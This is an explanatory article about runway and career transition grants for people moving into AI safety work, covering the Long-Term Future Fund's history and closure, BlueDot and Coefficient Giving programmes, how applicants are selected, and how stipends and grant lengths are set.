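# Runway grants for exploring a career in AI safety

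## What runway grants are and who makes them

A runway grant covers one person's living costs for some months so that they can train for AI safety work, or test whether it suits them, without holding another job. AI safety work is research, engineering and policy work that aims to keep advanced AI systems from causing large-scale harm. Start-up founders use "runway" to mean the time a company has before its cash runs out. Funders mostly call these grants "career transition grants" or "upskilling grants", where upskilling means studying full-time or part-time to gain the skills that a kind of work requires. The practice grew up within effective altruism, a movement whose members use evidence and argument to work out how their money and careers can do the most good.

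Many of the early grants came from the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), which was open from 2017 to 2026. It was one of the EA Funds, which pool donations and let specialists choose the grants. In 2020, according to EA Funds' *Long-Term Future Fund*, the specialists were five volunteer fund managers, who assessed applications and voted on grants. The fund covered global catastrophic risks, especially advanced AI and pandemics.

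### Project grants, fellowships and jobs

A project grant pays for an output. *April 2023* (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), a payout report in which the LTFF lists its grants for a period and gives reasons for some of them, describes a typical one: $23,544 to Daniel Filan for twelve more episodes of a podcast on AI risk, which any donor could later count. A person on a runway grant may also write posts or replicate papers, but largely as practice. The funder hopes the person will turn out to be able to do the work, or will find out early that they cannot.

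A fellowship comes with a mentor and a cohort, while someone on a runway grant has to find their own teachers and set their own syllabus. MATS, a fellowship first called SERI MATS, pairs new researchers in alignment (the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend) with established ones. When the LTFF gave it $316,000 in June 2022, the programme lasted eight weeks and ran from a shared office in Berkeley. People often do one and then the other. Viktoria Malyasova received $4,400 in July 2022 to study one mathematical approach to alignment before starting at MATS, and many MATS fellows later received LTFF grants for independent projects.

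A job brings a salary, a manager and a desk. Caleb Parikh, who then directed EA Funds, conceded in the same payout report that the LTFF's grantees got no health insurance, office space or operations support, and often less financial security than employees. The legal form differs too. BlueDot Impact, a British organisation that runs courses on AI safety, states in BlueDot's *Career Transition Grants* that its money is neither a salary nor a contract for services, and that grantees are not its employees, workers or contractors. (Its own term is "fellowship grant", which is confusing, since no taught cohort comes with it.)

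Some grants fit more than one of these categories. In June 2022, an anonymous LTFF grantee received $43,600 to spend seven months doing independent research on interpretability (the study of what goes on inside AI models) and learning machine learning engineering. This could be considered a project grant for the research or a runway grant for the learning, depending on which part one emphasizes.

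### Why funders pay people to learn

The basic case for runway grants is that a physicist or software engineer who wants to do AI safety research usually needs months of study first. Few people can live on savings that long, and employers hire people who already have the skills. Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic funder called Open Philanthropy until 2025, describes example applicants on its programme page, *Career development and transition funding*. Those who want to study or explore on their own mostly ask for three to six months of funding. One is a recent physics PhD who plans six months of self-guided machine learning study and interpretability projects.

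Getting into AI safety was hard even for people who had already made some progress. When the LTFF gave Joseph Bloom $50,000 in early 2023, he already had a first interpretability result and had done well on a training course. The fund manager Thomas Larsen still thought it likely that no AI safety organisation would hire him, because the jobs were so competitive. Fellowships could not take everyone either. MATS generally had many more qualified applicants than places.

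Another fund manager, Oliver Habryka, gave a different reason in EA Funds' *April 2019* (2019), when he recommended $30,000 for Tegan McCaslin, a researcher who had just left one organisation and was looking for another. He argued that low salaries in the field had left people with little saved, so when a job did not work out they entered an "emergency mode" in which the need for short-term income left little room for learning and research. On this view, a grant helps people make a better decision about what to do next, as well as build skills. It also helps people already in the field. Habryka thought they took fewer resources to move than newcomers, who need years to show that others can trust them.

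When BlueDot launched its courses, it made the milder claim that many people already have the skills to contribute and want support in switching careers. That is a weaker argument for paying living costs, because courses and contacts might be enough. None of these arguments shows that a particular applicant needs the money. Some would have switched anyway, a little later or on their own savings, so a grant to them has little counterfactual value (the difference between what happens with the grant and what would have happened without it).

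American and British charities also need a charitable reason to pay someone's rent. At the request of the LTFF's legal team, the April 2023 payout report ends with a "special note on upskilling grants". According to the note, one of the fund's charitable purposes is to get "qualified and thoughtful individuals" to work on answers to global catastrophic risks. The fund pursued this by paying such people to study subjects such as AI alignment, in the hope that they would "become more knowledgeable" or perhaps move their careers into the field. Under this wording, the learning itself is the public benefit, so a grantee who studies seriously and then decides against AI safety has still served the stated purpose.

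### From one small grant to hundreds

Grants for individuals' living costs existed before the LTFF made them. In 2017 the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), the charity that then ran EA Funds, opened a scheme that offered individuals up to £100,000 for periods from a month to several years. CEA's *Announcing Effective Altruism Grants* lists living costs among the expenses it would consider. The first round came to £369,924, according to CEA's *Effective Altruism Grants project update*.

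The LTFF made its first clear upskilling grant in its April 2019 round, giving Orpheus Lummis $10,000 to study before a PhD in machine learning. His plan included working through standard textbooks, writing well-known reinforcement learning algorithms from scratch and joining an AI safety reading group in Montreal. The grant was the smallest in the $875,150 round, and Habryka felt less confident about it than about any other he recommended. He argued that, in general, time for self-study can matter a great deal to people entering alignment, especially those whose academic path might otherwise lead them straight into making AI more capable.

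In August 2019 the fund gave $23,000 to Stag Lynn for a year of "leveling up various technical skills", in the words of EA Funds' *August 2019* (2019), and $10,000 to Joar Skalse to study machine learning. The fund manager Alex Zhu said he did not yet know which projects Lynn would pursue, but argued that a year of building skills would do more good than finishing an undergraduate degree or taking a full-time job.

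The Long-Term Future Fund grew after it stopped running three fixed rounds a year and let people apply at any time. Asya Bergal, who pushed for the change as chair, reports in *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund* (2023) that the fund received 211 applications in 2020 and made 34 grants, worth about $1.3 million. From March 2022 to March 2023, it received 878 applications and made 263 grants, worth about $9.1 million. Most of the managers still worked on the fund three to ten hours a week alongside their main jobs, and Bergal thought it had become much less reliable for applicants as a result.

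These totals cover every kind of grant, including grants to organisations. The fund paid out 327 grants from January 2022 to April 2023, and its payout report for that period has no separate category for upskilling. The report's public list leaves out 52 grantees who asked not to appear, but it contains dozens of grants for study, which vary widely in size. Amrita Nair received $1,000 for three months of upskilling to test personal fit (how well a person's abilities and motivation suit a kind of work, judged by trying it). An anonymous grantee received $110,000 for a year of study in alignment. Brian Porter received $60,000 to spend a year moving from academic philosophy into alignment research.

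Money became scarcer after the crypto exchange FTX, whose founders had been major donors to effective altruist causes, collapsed in November 2022. The LTFF raised its funding bar, the lowest expected value at which a fund will make a grant. *May 2023 to March 2024* (Zhang, Parikh and colleagues, 2024) reports 141 grants worth $5.36 million over those eleven months, or about 13 a month, down from about 20 a month in the previous sixteen months.

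### Why the LTFF closed

According to EA Forum's *Transformative AI Fund* (2026), EA Funds announced the LTFF's closing and launched a successor, the Transformative AI Fund, on 11 August 2026. EA Funds said at the launch that the LTFF had made more than 820 grants totalling just under $35 million. The LTFF made about two-fifths of those grants in the sixteen months from January 2022.

Parikh, by then the fund's head, gave the reasons for closing the fund in *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* (2026), but warned that other managers might not share all of them. Few other funders made AI safety grants in 2017. Others had since built high-volume programmes, which he said now pay for career transition grants, among other things. The managers also had other work that they thought was more valuable. Habryka, for example, had started Lightcone Commons, a platform where several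 funders allocate money together. Hiring full-time staff might have eased the load, but Parikh doubted that full-time grantmakers develop deep views of a field they no longer work in.

The remaining reason, legal risk, bears most directly on runway grants. Many of the grants that most excited the managers also created the most risk for CEA, and Parikh's first example is grants to individuals rather than organisations. These riskier grants took disproportionate time, and he found himself adjusting what he would consider to fit what CEA could handle. As early as the April 2019 round, CEA had refused to approve $20,000 for Lauren Lee because the request did not meet the legal requirements for individual grants, and a private donor eventually paid instead. Parikh called CEA's caution a reasonable tradeoff, but one he did not want to make himself.

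He did not say whether the career grants had worked, so the closing is poor evidence either way. It is better evidence that a small grant to a person can take a charity more work than its size suggests.

The old managers were to direct about three-quarters of the remaining money, or $2.8 million, to existing applicants and other projects, mainly through the first round of Lightcone Commons, which also accepts applications from individuals. The other $0.9 million or so was seed money for the successor.

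### What the successor funds for individuals

The Transformative AI Fund has a full-time team under Lowe Lundin. According to EA Funds' *Transformative AI Fund*, it supports individuals starting new projects, typically with $10,000 to $150,000 and rarely with more than $300,000, and it also lists training for researchers and practitioners. It does not fund work on biosecurity or nuclear risk except where they overlap with AI, so a biologist who wants to retrain for general pandemic work, which the LTFF could support, has to seek funding elsewhere.

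The fund can support training, but that is not its purpose. EA Funds argued in its launch post that the field already does a lot to develop people, including through upskilling grants, and much less to help start organisations. It cited an estimate by Nan Ransohoff that wealth from AI could add $37 billion to $100 billion a year to intended philanthropic spending, far more than existing organisations could absorb. If EA Funds is right, the case for another runway grant is weaker, because the grantee would finish training and then compete for too few jobs. The post gives no figures for how many trained people are waiting for jobs. EA Funds does accept that income is a problem, noting that applicants who cannot get money in time may settle for a PhD or a secure but less useful job.

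Giving What We Can's *Effective Altruism Funds* describes the new fund as not yet evaluated. The charity adviser had relied on the LTFF for its recommendations after a 2023 review, but it does not apply the review's conclusion to a different team.

### Where individuals can apply now

BlueDot now runs the programme closest to a pure runway grant. In early 2026 it was designing the programme, then called *The Bridge*, for people with a strong track record who were ready to leave their careers. By spring it was offering career transition grants to people in its network for upskilling, exploring and meeting people in the field. In the earlier version of *Career Transition Grants*, BlueDot warned against spending "six months alone with a laptop". The current version is open to people who have never taken a BlueDot course, covers biosecurity as well as AI, and puts more weight on producing something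 of value during the grant. Grants range from $20,000 to $200,000 and require full-time commitment.

People who need less can apply for a Rapid Grant of up to $20,000. BlueDot's *Rapid Grants* lists time and living costs among the things it covers, along with computing power, events and travel. The scheme began much smaller. BlueDot's *We've given out $50,000 in rapid grants* reports 77 grants averaging about $650, most of them for computing costs.

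On 23 November 2026, BlueDot's *Grants* reported totals to date of $5.3 million for 84 Career Transition Grants, an average of about $63,000 each, and $4.3 million for 1,359 Rapid Grants, an average of about $3,200. A Rapid Grant can pay for a short runway, but most are probably for something else, since the average one would not cover several months' rent in most large Western cities. The number of Career Transition Grants is therefore the better measure of how many people BlueDot has supported through a full-time transition.

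Coefficient Giving's programme is older and broader. It began in 2020, mainly to pay for graduate study. Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, later renamed the programme and explicitly opened it to people in mid-career and to periods of independent study and exploration, some of which it had already been funding. The programme still pays for master's degrees and PhDs, which BlueDot generally does not. Open Philanthropy's *Support for Career Development and Transitions* gives the sum recommended for 2022 to 2024 as $6,725,013. Because the programme covers degrees as well as self-study, only part of that will have gone to runway grants.

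The two funders have separate application forms but are connected. In May 2026 Coefficient Giving announced that it would assess applications jointly with BlueDot for several weeks but make the final decisions itself. It has also funded BlueDot's general running costs (Open Philanthropy, *BlueDot Impact General Support*, 2024), and it supplied about 45% of the LTFF's funding in 2022.

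## Choosing whom to fund

Most people who apply for a runway grant have done little AI safety work yet, so funders have to judge them on other evidence. The LTFF's eligibility criteria, which Parikh wrote out in an appendix to the payout report by Bergal and colleagues, allowed applications from beginners, people considering a career switch and people with several years' experience. Applicants had to show that they had the skills for the work or study they planned, through experience, credentials or "a particularly remarkable application". People who wanted time to study also had to show a strong interest in a priority area such as AI risk, though an application that showed familiarity with the field could be enough.

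BlueDot has raised its requirements and now looks for "concrete recent action", such as research, writing, policy work or organising. An intention to enter the field is not enough, but strong work from another field can count. Applicants send work samples, a budget, milestones for the grant period and a theory of change, which explains how their work could reduce catastrophic risk. They don't need a fixed career plan, but BlueDot expects a serious hypothesis about their career and a way to test it. BlueDot may ask an expert or a reference about a promising application, and it interviews some applicants. A decision takes about two weeks.

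Coefficient Giving's application is more like one for a university, with a 250-word proposal, a 250-word personal statement, a CV, a rough budget and academic transcripts. The funder accepts that a plan may be unlikely to work out, but it wants evidence that the applicant has thought critically about the plan, including how the career would reduce risk. A recent graduate with good marks and little else to show may therefore have a better chance there than at BlueDot. Coefficient Giving also takes applicants from any country, while BlueDot cannot send money to 23 countries, including China, India and Russia.

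### Scores and the funding bar

At the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), one fund manager took charge of each application and scored it from -5 to +5. Other managers could add their own scores, and the fund made the grant if the average passed a threshold. *What Does a Marginal Grant at LTFF Look Like?* (Zhang and Parikh, 2023) gives the threshold as 2.0 before November 2022, 2.5 from then until July 2023, and 2.9 in August 2023. Managers scored precisely only near the threshold, since a clear yes or no did not need an exact number.

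By 2023 only one fund manager looked at most applications, with the chair providing a second check, Bergal writes in *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund*, so there were often few scores to average. When several managers did give scores, one high score could be enough to get a grant funded. Scores of 5, 2 and 2 average 3.0 and would have passed the 2.9 bar, while three scores of 2.8 would have failed. According to Zhang and colleagues, the managers leaned towards funding when one of them was very excited and the others were neutral, because they thought individual excitement was better than consensus for finding the rare big successes.

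The fund became much more selective over these years. Applications rose from an average of 35 a month in the second half of 2021 to 69 in 2022 and 90 in early 2023. Excluding desk rejections (applications that managers turn down without a full assessment), the fund accepted 50.0% of applications from January 2022 to April 2023 and 23.7% (159 of 672) in the next eleven months. Applications had stopped rising by then, averaging 75 a month including desk rejections. The shortage of money probably explains most of the drop in the acceptance rate.

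Bergal and colleagues calculated that the bar set at the end of 2022 would have excluded 28% of the grants the fund had made earlier that year, assuming that managers' scores were comparable across the two periods. Zhang describes a familiar type of applicant, a late undergraduate or recent graduate of a top university who wants to take a course on AI safety, or to read and think about which risks matter most. These applicants have joined a local group and seem more able than average, but not exceptional. Zhang thought the median application of this kind fell just above the old bar of 2.0 and a bit below 2.5. The fund might therefore have accepted such an applicant in mid-2022 but rejected the same person a year later.

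The cost of a grant mattered as well as the quality of the application. Zhang and Parikh combined real applications into fictional ones and sorted these into five tiers by how much money the fund would need to raise before it could fund them. A four-month stipend of $7,500 for a physics PhD student moving into AI safety was in the second-best tier, while a one-year grant of $85,000 for a computer science PhD graduate whose earlier upskilling grant had produced no substantial results was in the fourth.

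By November 2023, even a fairly strong career changer could be turned down. Parikh's *Hypothetical grants that the Long-Term Future Fund narrowly rejected* includes a software engineer with seven years' experience at prominent tech companies, who wanted $50,000 for six months of courses, interpretability experiments and interview preparation. The engineer had changed careers successfully before and co-ran an effective altruism group. A year later, the Long-Term Future Fund's *The grant decision boundary* described nine fictionalised applications just above or below the funding bar. None was for study alone, and all nine applicants or teams had publications or a record of building something. Beginners were competing with applicants like these, though nine cases are not enough to show that the fund had stopped paying beginners.

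### What difference the money makes

Even a grant to a strong applicant may have little counterfactual value. Suppose a $40,000 grant raises a person's chance of entering the field from 30% to 50%. A fund that makes ten such grants spends $400,000 and sees five people enter, apparently for $80,000 each. But three of the five would have entered anyway, so the grants added only two people, at a cost of $200,000 each.

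The result depends heavily on the 30%, which nobody can observe. If the true figure were 40%, the $400,000 spent on the ten grants would have added only one person. A fund that calculates its cost per successful grantee would get the same number in either case.

The calculation also leaves out some benefits, since the three people who would have come anyway may come sooner. Suppose they arrive six months early, and the two additional entrants each stay in the field for five years. The grants then add ten years of work from the additional entrants and a year and a half from the early arrivals, which raises the benefit by 15%. Bryce Cai, a start-up founder who had a Coefficient Giving grant, seems to have arrived early in this way, and estimates that the move into AI safety would have come several months later without the money.

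The five who never enter may have gained something too. Finding out in six months that research does not suit them saves grantees years if they would otherwise have started a five-year doctorate, but very little time if a few rejected job applications would have taught them the same thing. The calculation also omits the possibility that an additional entrant takes a job that an equally good candidate would have filled, and so adds nothing, at least for a while.

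BlueDot tells applicants that their transition "does not need to be impossible" without the grant, and asks how the money would change its timing, focus, ambition, quality or likelihood. Coefficient Giving looks more at applicants' other sources of money. It may turn down a promising applicant who has equivalent support elsewhere, but it will consider people whose existing funding comes with serious restrictions, such as teaching duties. BlueDot's test seems better for runway grants, because the usual alternative is a slower, part-time transition paid for out of savings or a salary. But it is also easier to pass. Almost anyone can truthfully say that $60,000 would speed them up, so the assessor still has to decide how much starting a few months sooner is worth.

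Funders seldom calculate a grant's cost-effectiveness. In a Long-Term Future Fund (2023) discussion with readers, a fund manager guessed that managers made explicit cost-effectiveness estimates for 5–20% of grants. More often, they reasoned about alternatives in a few sentences of judgement.

### Thomas Larsen's case for Joseph Bloom

Larsen's write-up of Joseph Bloom's $50,000 research grant gives that reasoning in full. The grant funded six months' work on decision transformers, AI models that choose actions by predicting the next step in a sequence. Bloom wanted to find their circuits, the groups of connected parts that together carry out a function.

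Larsen first considered Bloom's work. Bloom had already found circuits in a decision transformer trained on a simple task, and the write-up was solid enough to change some of Larsen's expectations about what such training produces. Larsen also thought that few people were doing interpretability on models trained through reward, and that this work was very relevant to safety. Larsen then considered a reference, who placed Bloom among the top three participants in ARENA, a training course for alignment engineers, and said Bloom was very motivated and took initiative.

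Next Larsen asked what Bloom would do without the grant. Bloom would probably look for money elsewhere and, if that failed, try for a research engineering job at an organisation such as Redwood Research or Conjecture. Larsen thought such a job would be better than the grant, because people are generally more productive in an organisation than on their own, and encouraged Bloom to apply. But Bloom would probably not get one, and in that case Larsen thought it "great to pay him" for independent research.

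So the case for the grant assumed that a better option would probably fail. That is reasonable, but it makes the grant's value depend on a guess about the job market. If Bloom could have had a job at Redwood, the grant might have done harm by making it easier not to take one. Larsen addressed this risk by giving advice along with the money.

Much of this also applies to someone who wants to study. Their alternatives matter just as much, and a reference can still describe how fast they learn. But they usually lack an early result, which was a large part of the case for funding Bloom. A funder can ask for a small substitute, such as a replicated paper or a finished course project. BlueDot does roughly this when it asks for work samples.

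### Applicants whom others turned down

A fund that looks for people with no other source of money will also attract people whom other funders rejected for good reason, a problem called adverse selection. Stein-Perlman (2026), in *Some things I noticed while LARPing as a grantmaker*, explains it mostly as a winner's curse, in which a funder's money makes the difference only when all other funders have declined, and they may have known something that this one doesn't.

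Linchuan Zhang (2023), in *Select examples of adverse selection in longtermist grantmaking*, gives anonymised cases, mostly from the LTFF. In perhaps the most common case, the fund had supported the person before and thought the results too mediocre to fund them again. Another past grantee had delivered no results and had not explained why. In other cases Zhang looked into rumours and found serious character problems, such as credible evidence of plagiarism or faked data. Some private donors told an LTFF manager that they had funded projects quickly because they were confident the LTFF would have funded them. The LTFF had already rejected several of those projects.

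Funders can also be too cautious. Zhang once had minor worries about an applicant and started to investigate, then learned that another funder had already funded the applicant without the same checks. As far as Zhang could later tell, none of the worries came true.

A commenter from Manifund, another grantmaking platform, replied that funders should behave more like seed investors, who accept 99 failures for one huge success. The commenter imagined 100 projects, of which one is worth +1,000, four are worth -100 each and the rest nothing. Funding all of them yields +600, and a cautious funder who picked ten might easily miss the +1,000 project. If instead two projects were worth +1,000 each and three were worth -1,000 each, funding everything would yield -1,000, and a funder would do better by filtering carefully. Someone who studies at home for six months can do little damage to anyone else,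 so runway grants look more like the first case. The exceptions are grants to people with a record of dishonesty, since the money may help them into positions of trust.

A funder unsure how much weight to give an earlier rejection can ask the funder that made it, as Stein-Perlman also recommends. Zhang notes that funders mostly reject projects because the expected results do not justify the cost. When the LTFF was turning down three applicants in four, a rejection often meant only that money was short. One commenter on Zhang's post thought asking was worthwhile for grants above about $50,000 but not for smaller ones, because each extra check delays the applicant's money. Another disliked funders privately sharing negative opinions that the applicant never sees, and argued that someone who fails once on a small grant should be free to try again elsewhere.

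### References and personal networks

References matter a lot when applicants have little work to judge. In March 2023 the LTFF gave $167,480 to a team of four who wanted to continue a project from MATS on detecting dishonesty in AI systems. None of them had an established research record, and Larsen did not find their ideas amazing. Strong references from the researchers Colin Burns and John Wentworth made Larsen "a lot more excited".

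But only some applicants know people like Burns and Wentworth. Rebecca Kagan, a former LTFF manager, criticized the fund in a comment on Bergal's reflections, writing that fund managers had very little time and so relied on personal networks and other people's impressions, and that known applicants were much more likely to get money. The fund found it easy to support people in the effective altruism and rationalist communities, Kagan wrote, and often missed promising people outside them. This matters especially for runway grants, since many of the people who could most usefully move into the field are not in it yet.

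Kagan wanted to hire managers with more time and less expertise, but Bergal was doubtful. In Bergal's experience, weaker assessors sometimes rejected grants that looked really good or missed a serious problem, and checking their summaries meant reading the whole application. The LTFF's successor has moved closer to Kagan's proposal by hiring full-time staff, though its first reports are not due until the end of 2026.

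Open application forms help outsiders a little. EA Funds argues that taking applications from anyone turns up ideas nobody would have thought to ask for. But if an assessor then asks two friends about each applicant, personal connections again influence who gets funded. BlueDot gives outsiders a better chance by contacting references only when the answer could change its decision, and by being willing to judge work from other fields.

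### Studying alone, joining MATS or taking a degree

Another objection is that people learn badly on their own. They have nobody to tell them that a research question is hopeless, and months without colleagues can be hard on them. If so, funders might do better to pay for more places in MATS. Parikh praised the programme for adding substantially to the supply of mentors and for looking after its fellows, often by helping with housing. However, it offered fewer natural routes into a job with a manager than an internship did.

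The LTFF compared Gabriel Mukobi, who asked for $40,680 towards nine months of a master's degree at Stanford, with the weakest MATS graduates it would still fund. Managers judged that Mukobi was more self-motivated than the median one and better at choosing a direction. They also thought a master's student faced less personal risk than an independent researcher, because universities provide more social support, and that the degree would help with a later PhD or a policy job. But Mukobi might get less mentoring in alignment than people who stayed on at MATS, and some managers were unsure whether master's degrees were worth funding at all.

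Funders disagree more sharply about doctorates. Coefficient Giving pays for them, but BlueDot generally does not, because it thinks that for most people neither a master's nor a PhD is the most direct route into useful work. A doctorate can be cheap by the month. In one of the LTFF's fictionalised cases from 2024, the applicant asked for $175,000 for three years, or about $4,900 a month, compared with about $8,300 a month for Bloom. But a doctorate commits the student for far longer, and a runway grant lets a funder stop after six months.

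MATS had more qualified applicants than places, so many people could not have joined it instead of studying alone. A grantee can also have a mentor without joining a programme. In March 2023 the LTFF gave Max Kaufmann $45,000 for nine months' work with the alignment researcher Owain Evans and others, and Rusheb Shah $50,000 for six months of upskilling that combined self-study with collaboration. An applicant can answer much of the objection to studying alone by naming someone who has agreed to meet them regularly, but this does not guarantee a grant. Zhang mentions applicants whose fairly prominent mentors were excited about a project when the fund's managers and advisers were not.

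### Whether sorting applications is worth the time

Stein-Perlman argues that funders gain most from finding or creating exceptional projects, and relatively little from sorting those near the funding bar. Moving $1 million from a project at the bar to one ten times as good produces a gain worth $9 million. Correctly accepting a $1 million project at 1.5 times the bar, or rejecting one at half the bar, produces a gain of $500,000. For a $40,000 runway grant, the gain would be $360,000 for finding an exceptional person and $20,000 for getting a borderline decision right. The other work a senior researcher could do in a few days can easily be worth more than $20,000.

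This is more an argument against long deliberation than against small grants. When a reader objected that $5,000 or $10,000 can sometimes do as much good as $200,000 elsewhere, Stein-Perlman agreed that small opportunities can be great, and suggested funding every one that is in scope, seems great and could hardly turn out much worse than wasting the money. Stein-Perlman warned that many of these views were not based on practical experience.

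Coefficient Giving has acted on similar reasoning. In a May 2026 recruitment post, it said it expected a new AI grantmaker to direct more than $30 million in the first year. That would take about 480 Career Transition Grants at BlueDot's average of about $63,000, or nearly two every working day. As Coefficient Giving's staff came to expect powerful AI sooner, they spent more of their time recruiting founders for organisations they thought should exist, and closed a call for proposals to free up time. They kept the career programme open, with BlueDot's help. This division of labour makes sense because an open programme can reach people whom staff have never heard of and so could not recruit.

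According to the same post, many employees of frontier AI companies expect AI to take over AI research and development fully within a year or two. If they are right, six months of study on a runway grant would use up a quarter to a half of the time in which a person's work could still shape what happens. Nan Ransohoff, whom EA Funds cites, argues that the next 12 to 18 months will largely determine whether the field has enough organisations in time.

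If only work done in the next two years counts, the two additional entrants from the invented fund's ten grants contribute three years of work together after six months of training. The three who would have come anyway contribute an extra year and a half by arriving early, which is now a third of the total. Each extra year of work costs about $89,000, compared with about $35,000 when careers lasted five years. On these assumptions, training still adds useful work, but funders should prefer people who need less of it. They should also worry less about funding applicants who would eventually have made the move anyway, because getting them there six months sooner is now a much larger share of what the grants can achieve.

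## Setting the money, the length and the terms

A funder has to decide how much to pay each person it chooses, for how long and on what conditions. Funders usually start from the applicant's own budget, so applicants face these questions first. Jay Bailey, a software engineer in Brisbane who applied to the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) in 2022, spent days deciding how much to ask for. He gave the fund three options: 50%, 75% or 100% of his contractor earnings. He told the fund's managers that he did not expect the highest figure and would have to think about whether to accept the lowest. They gave him 75%, plus money for tutoring and computing. Bailey published the details in *Reflections on my 5-month alignment upskilling grant*, partly to save other applicants the same worry.

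### The 70% rule

Parikh explained the LTFF's rough method for setting stipends in another appendix to the payout report by Bergal and colleagues. After deciding that someone was worth funding, a fund manager estimated what that person would earn in industry for similar work in the place where they planned to spend the grant. The manager then compared the request with 70% of that salary. If the two were close, the fund paid what the applicant had asked for. If not, the manager considered raising or lowering the figure based on factors such as the applicant's track record. The fund's chair and the director of EA Funds then reviewed the amount.

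Suppose an engineer could earn $120,000 a year in their city. Seventy per cent of that is $84,000 a year, or $42,000 for six months. A manager would probably approve a request for $45,000 unchanged and cut a request for $60,000. A manager might raise a request for $25,000, but Parikh said managers were more likely to lower a high request than to raise a low one. Low requests therefore tended to result in small grants. Bailey's middle option was close enough to 70% for a manager to accept it unchanged.

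Habryka used nearly the same rule, industry pay minus 30%, but thought self-employed people should get about 20–40% more than employees because they cover health insurance, payroll taxes and administration that an employer often handles. In the example, this would raise the $84,000 to between $100,800 and $117,600 and cancel much of the discount. Parikh's procedure doesn't include this adjustment, so if Habryka's estimate is right, $84,000 is worth about as much to a grantee as a job paying $60,000 to $70,000, and the real pay cut is more than 40%. Bailey probably did better than this, since contractors usually charge more than employees earn to cover the same costs.

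In a question session that EA Funds held in December 2020, a commenter calculated that being employed through an institution would cost more than being self-employed for their own project in the United States. Self-employment tax came to about as much as the combined payroll taxes of an employer and employee, and going through an institution also meant losing a tax deduction and paying the institution's overheads. The commenter warned that the answer could differ by country and income.

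### Why 70%, and when to depart from it

Habryka wanted a figure high enough that talented people would not stay in industry, but low enough to deter people mainly after the money. He worried that some would apply because they expected less supervision than in a job and thought they could get away with little visible progress. He also wanted a standard that applicants could work out for themselves, without much back and forth. Parikh added that some grantees could earn over $400,000 a year doing similar research at AI companies.

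The discount partly makes up for light supervision, because someone who gives up 30% of their pay has shown that they care about the work. But the discount only shows this for people who could get the industry job. For a recent graduate who has been looking for work for months, 70% of an engineer's salary is a large raise. The manager has to notice this when estimating the salary, and an applicant's CV may not show it.

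A guest manager at the fund, answering a prospective applicant's questions, said the main reasons for departing from 70% were the applicant's need (including the local cost of living and whether they had a family), the quality of the research, and how much the applicant could earn in industry. The fund probably would not pay 70% to someone who could earn $300,000, but it might pay 100% or more to someone whose alternative was $50,000. This makes sense, since 70% of the lower salary is $35,000 a year before tax, which is hard to live on in many cities, while few people need $210,000 to study.

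One reader of the payout report asked why the LTFF did not use academic salaries instead, since most of its individual grantees seemed to be doing academic-style research. Another replied that much of a professor's pay consists of prestige and tenure, which the LTFF could not provide, so like a company it could really only pay in money. Readers also doubted that academic pay was as low as the University of California's general salary scale suggested. One found a Berkeley computer science professor earning over $300,000, and another found a second-year assistant professor earning $150,000.

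These replies work well for established researchers but are less convincing for people on runway grants. Many grantees are closer to graduate students, who live on much less than assistant professors do. If someone's realistic alternative is a PhD, a PhD stipend seems a fairer starting point than an engineer's salary. Comparing the grant with industry pay makes sense for people like Bailey, who would be leaving a well-paid job.

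Habryka began to doubt the rule after FTX collapsed, because many good projects could no longer get money at the old rates. He thought it plausible that the fund should cut stipends substantially and accept losing some talented people, but he was very unsure. A budget of $420,000 pays for ten six-month grants at $42,000, or fourteen at $30,000 (50% of the industry salary in the example). The lower rate does more good if the average person in the group of fourteen is worth more than about 71% as much as the average person in the group of ten. That could easily be true where applicants have savings or live somewhere cheap. It is less likely for people with children or large mortgages, who may not apply at the lower rate.

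The LTFF has since closed, as Parikh announced in *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, so its rule no longer applies. BlueDot agrees an amount and duration with each grantee based on their "plan and needs". An applicant who doesn't know how much to ask for can still start from 70%, but should add any insurance and tax that an employer would have paid.

### What grantees received

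The LTFF's actual grants varied far more than a flat 70% rule would suggest. These five, all from the payout report by Bergal and colleagues, were for study or career exploration:

| Grantee | Purpose | Total | Length | Per month |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Amrita Nair | Technical upskilling, to test fit | $1,000 | 3 months | $333 |
| Luca De Leo | Study and related projects | $14,000 | 12 months | $1,167 |
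| Peter Ruschhaupt | Exploring careers in AI governance | $20,000 | 3 months | $6,667 |
| Chu Chen | Technical upskilling | $96,000 | 12 months | $8,000 |
| Rusheb Shah | Self-study and collaboration | $50,000 | 6 months | $8,333 |

Shah's monthly rate was 25 times Nair's. If each grant were 70% of an industry salary, the annual salaries would be about $143,000 for Shah, $137,000 for Chen and under $6,000 for Nair. The first two are plausible for software engineers. Nair's grant may have covered only part of her costs or time, and the report does not include where she lived or how many hours she planned to work.

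Location explains some of the spread. Iván Godoy, who planned to start a research group in Buenos Aires, received $6,000 for six months of full-time study and research, or $1,000 a month. But in March 2023 the fund made two three-month upskilling grants to anonymous recipients that differed ninefold. It gave $5,300 to a mathematician at PhD level who planned to replicate an interpretability paper, and $48,000 to someone who, besides upskilling, would research ways to govern AI through hardware. The report gives no reason for the difference, though some of it may come from how much each person asked for.

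The same report lists Bailey's grant at $79,120. Spread over six months, that is about $13,200 a month, well above anything in the table, though it includes the tutoring and computing money. (Bailey applied in Australian dollars. If the fund listed the sum without converting it, the grant was roughly a third smaller than it looks.)

### How long to pay for

According to the guest manager, the LTFF was often excited to fund people for about six months to try out alignment research, and could then keep funding them if they seemed to be doing well. Coefficient Giving's examples range from three months, for a management consultant who wants to explore options and apply for jobs, to a year's sabbatical for a professor.

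Paying in stages saves money when many people turn out not to suit the work. At $84,000 each, funding ten people for a year costs $840,000. If the funder pays all ten for six months and then renews only the five who are doing well, it spends $630,000. The other five also get an earlier signal that they should try something else.

The grantees bear the uncertainty, though. Someone with a six-month grant has to start looking for a job or more funding around the fourth month, when they may have little to show. In *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund*, Bergal reports that the fund's median response time was 29 days from January 2022 to April 2023, and that the mean across all time was 54 days. A grantee who applied for renewal a month before the money ran out could easily have had a gap in income.

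Renewal was also harder to get than a first grant. In the 2020 question session, EA Funds said the LTFF would renew a grant if the person had made strong progress and independent work was still their best option. The fund would take chances on first grants that probably would not work out, but did not want to keep paying once they clearly had not. It expected most career transition grants to end without renewal. One manager explained that employers avoid risky candidates because firing people hurts morale, and that a period of funded work gives such candidates a portfolio to help them get a job.

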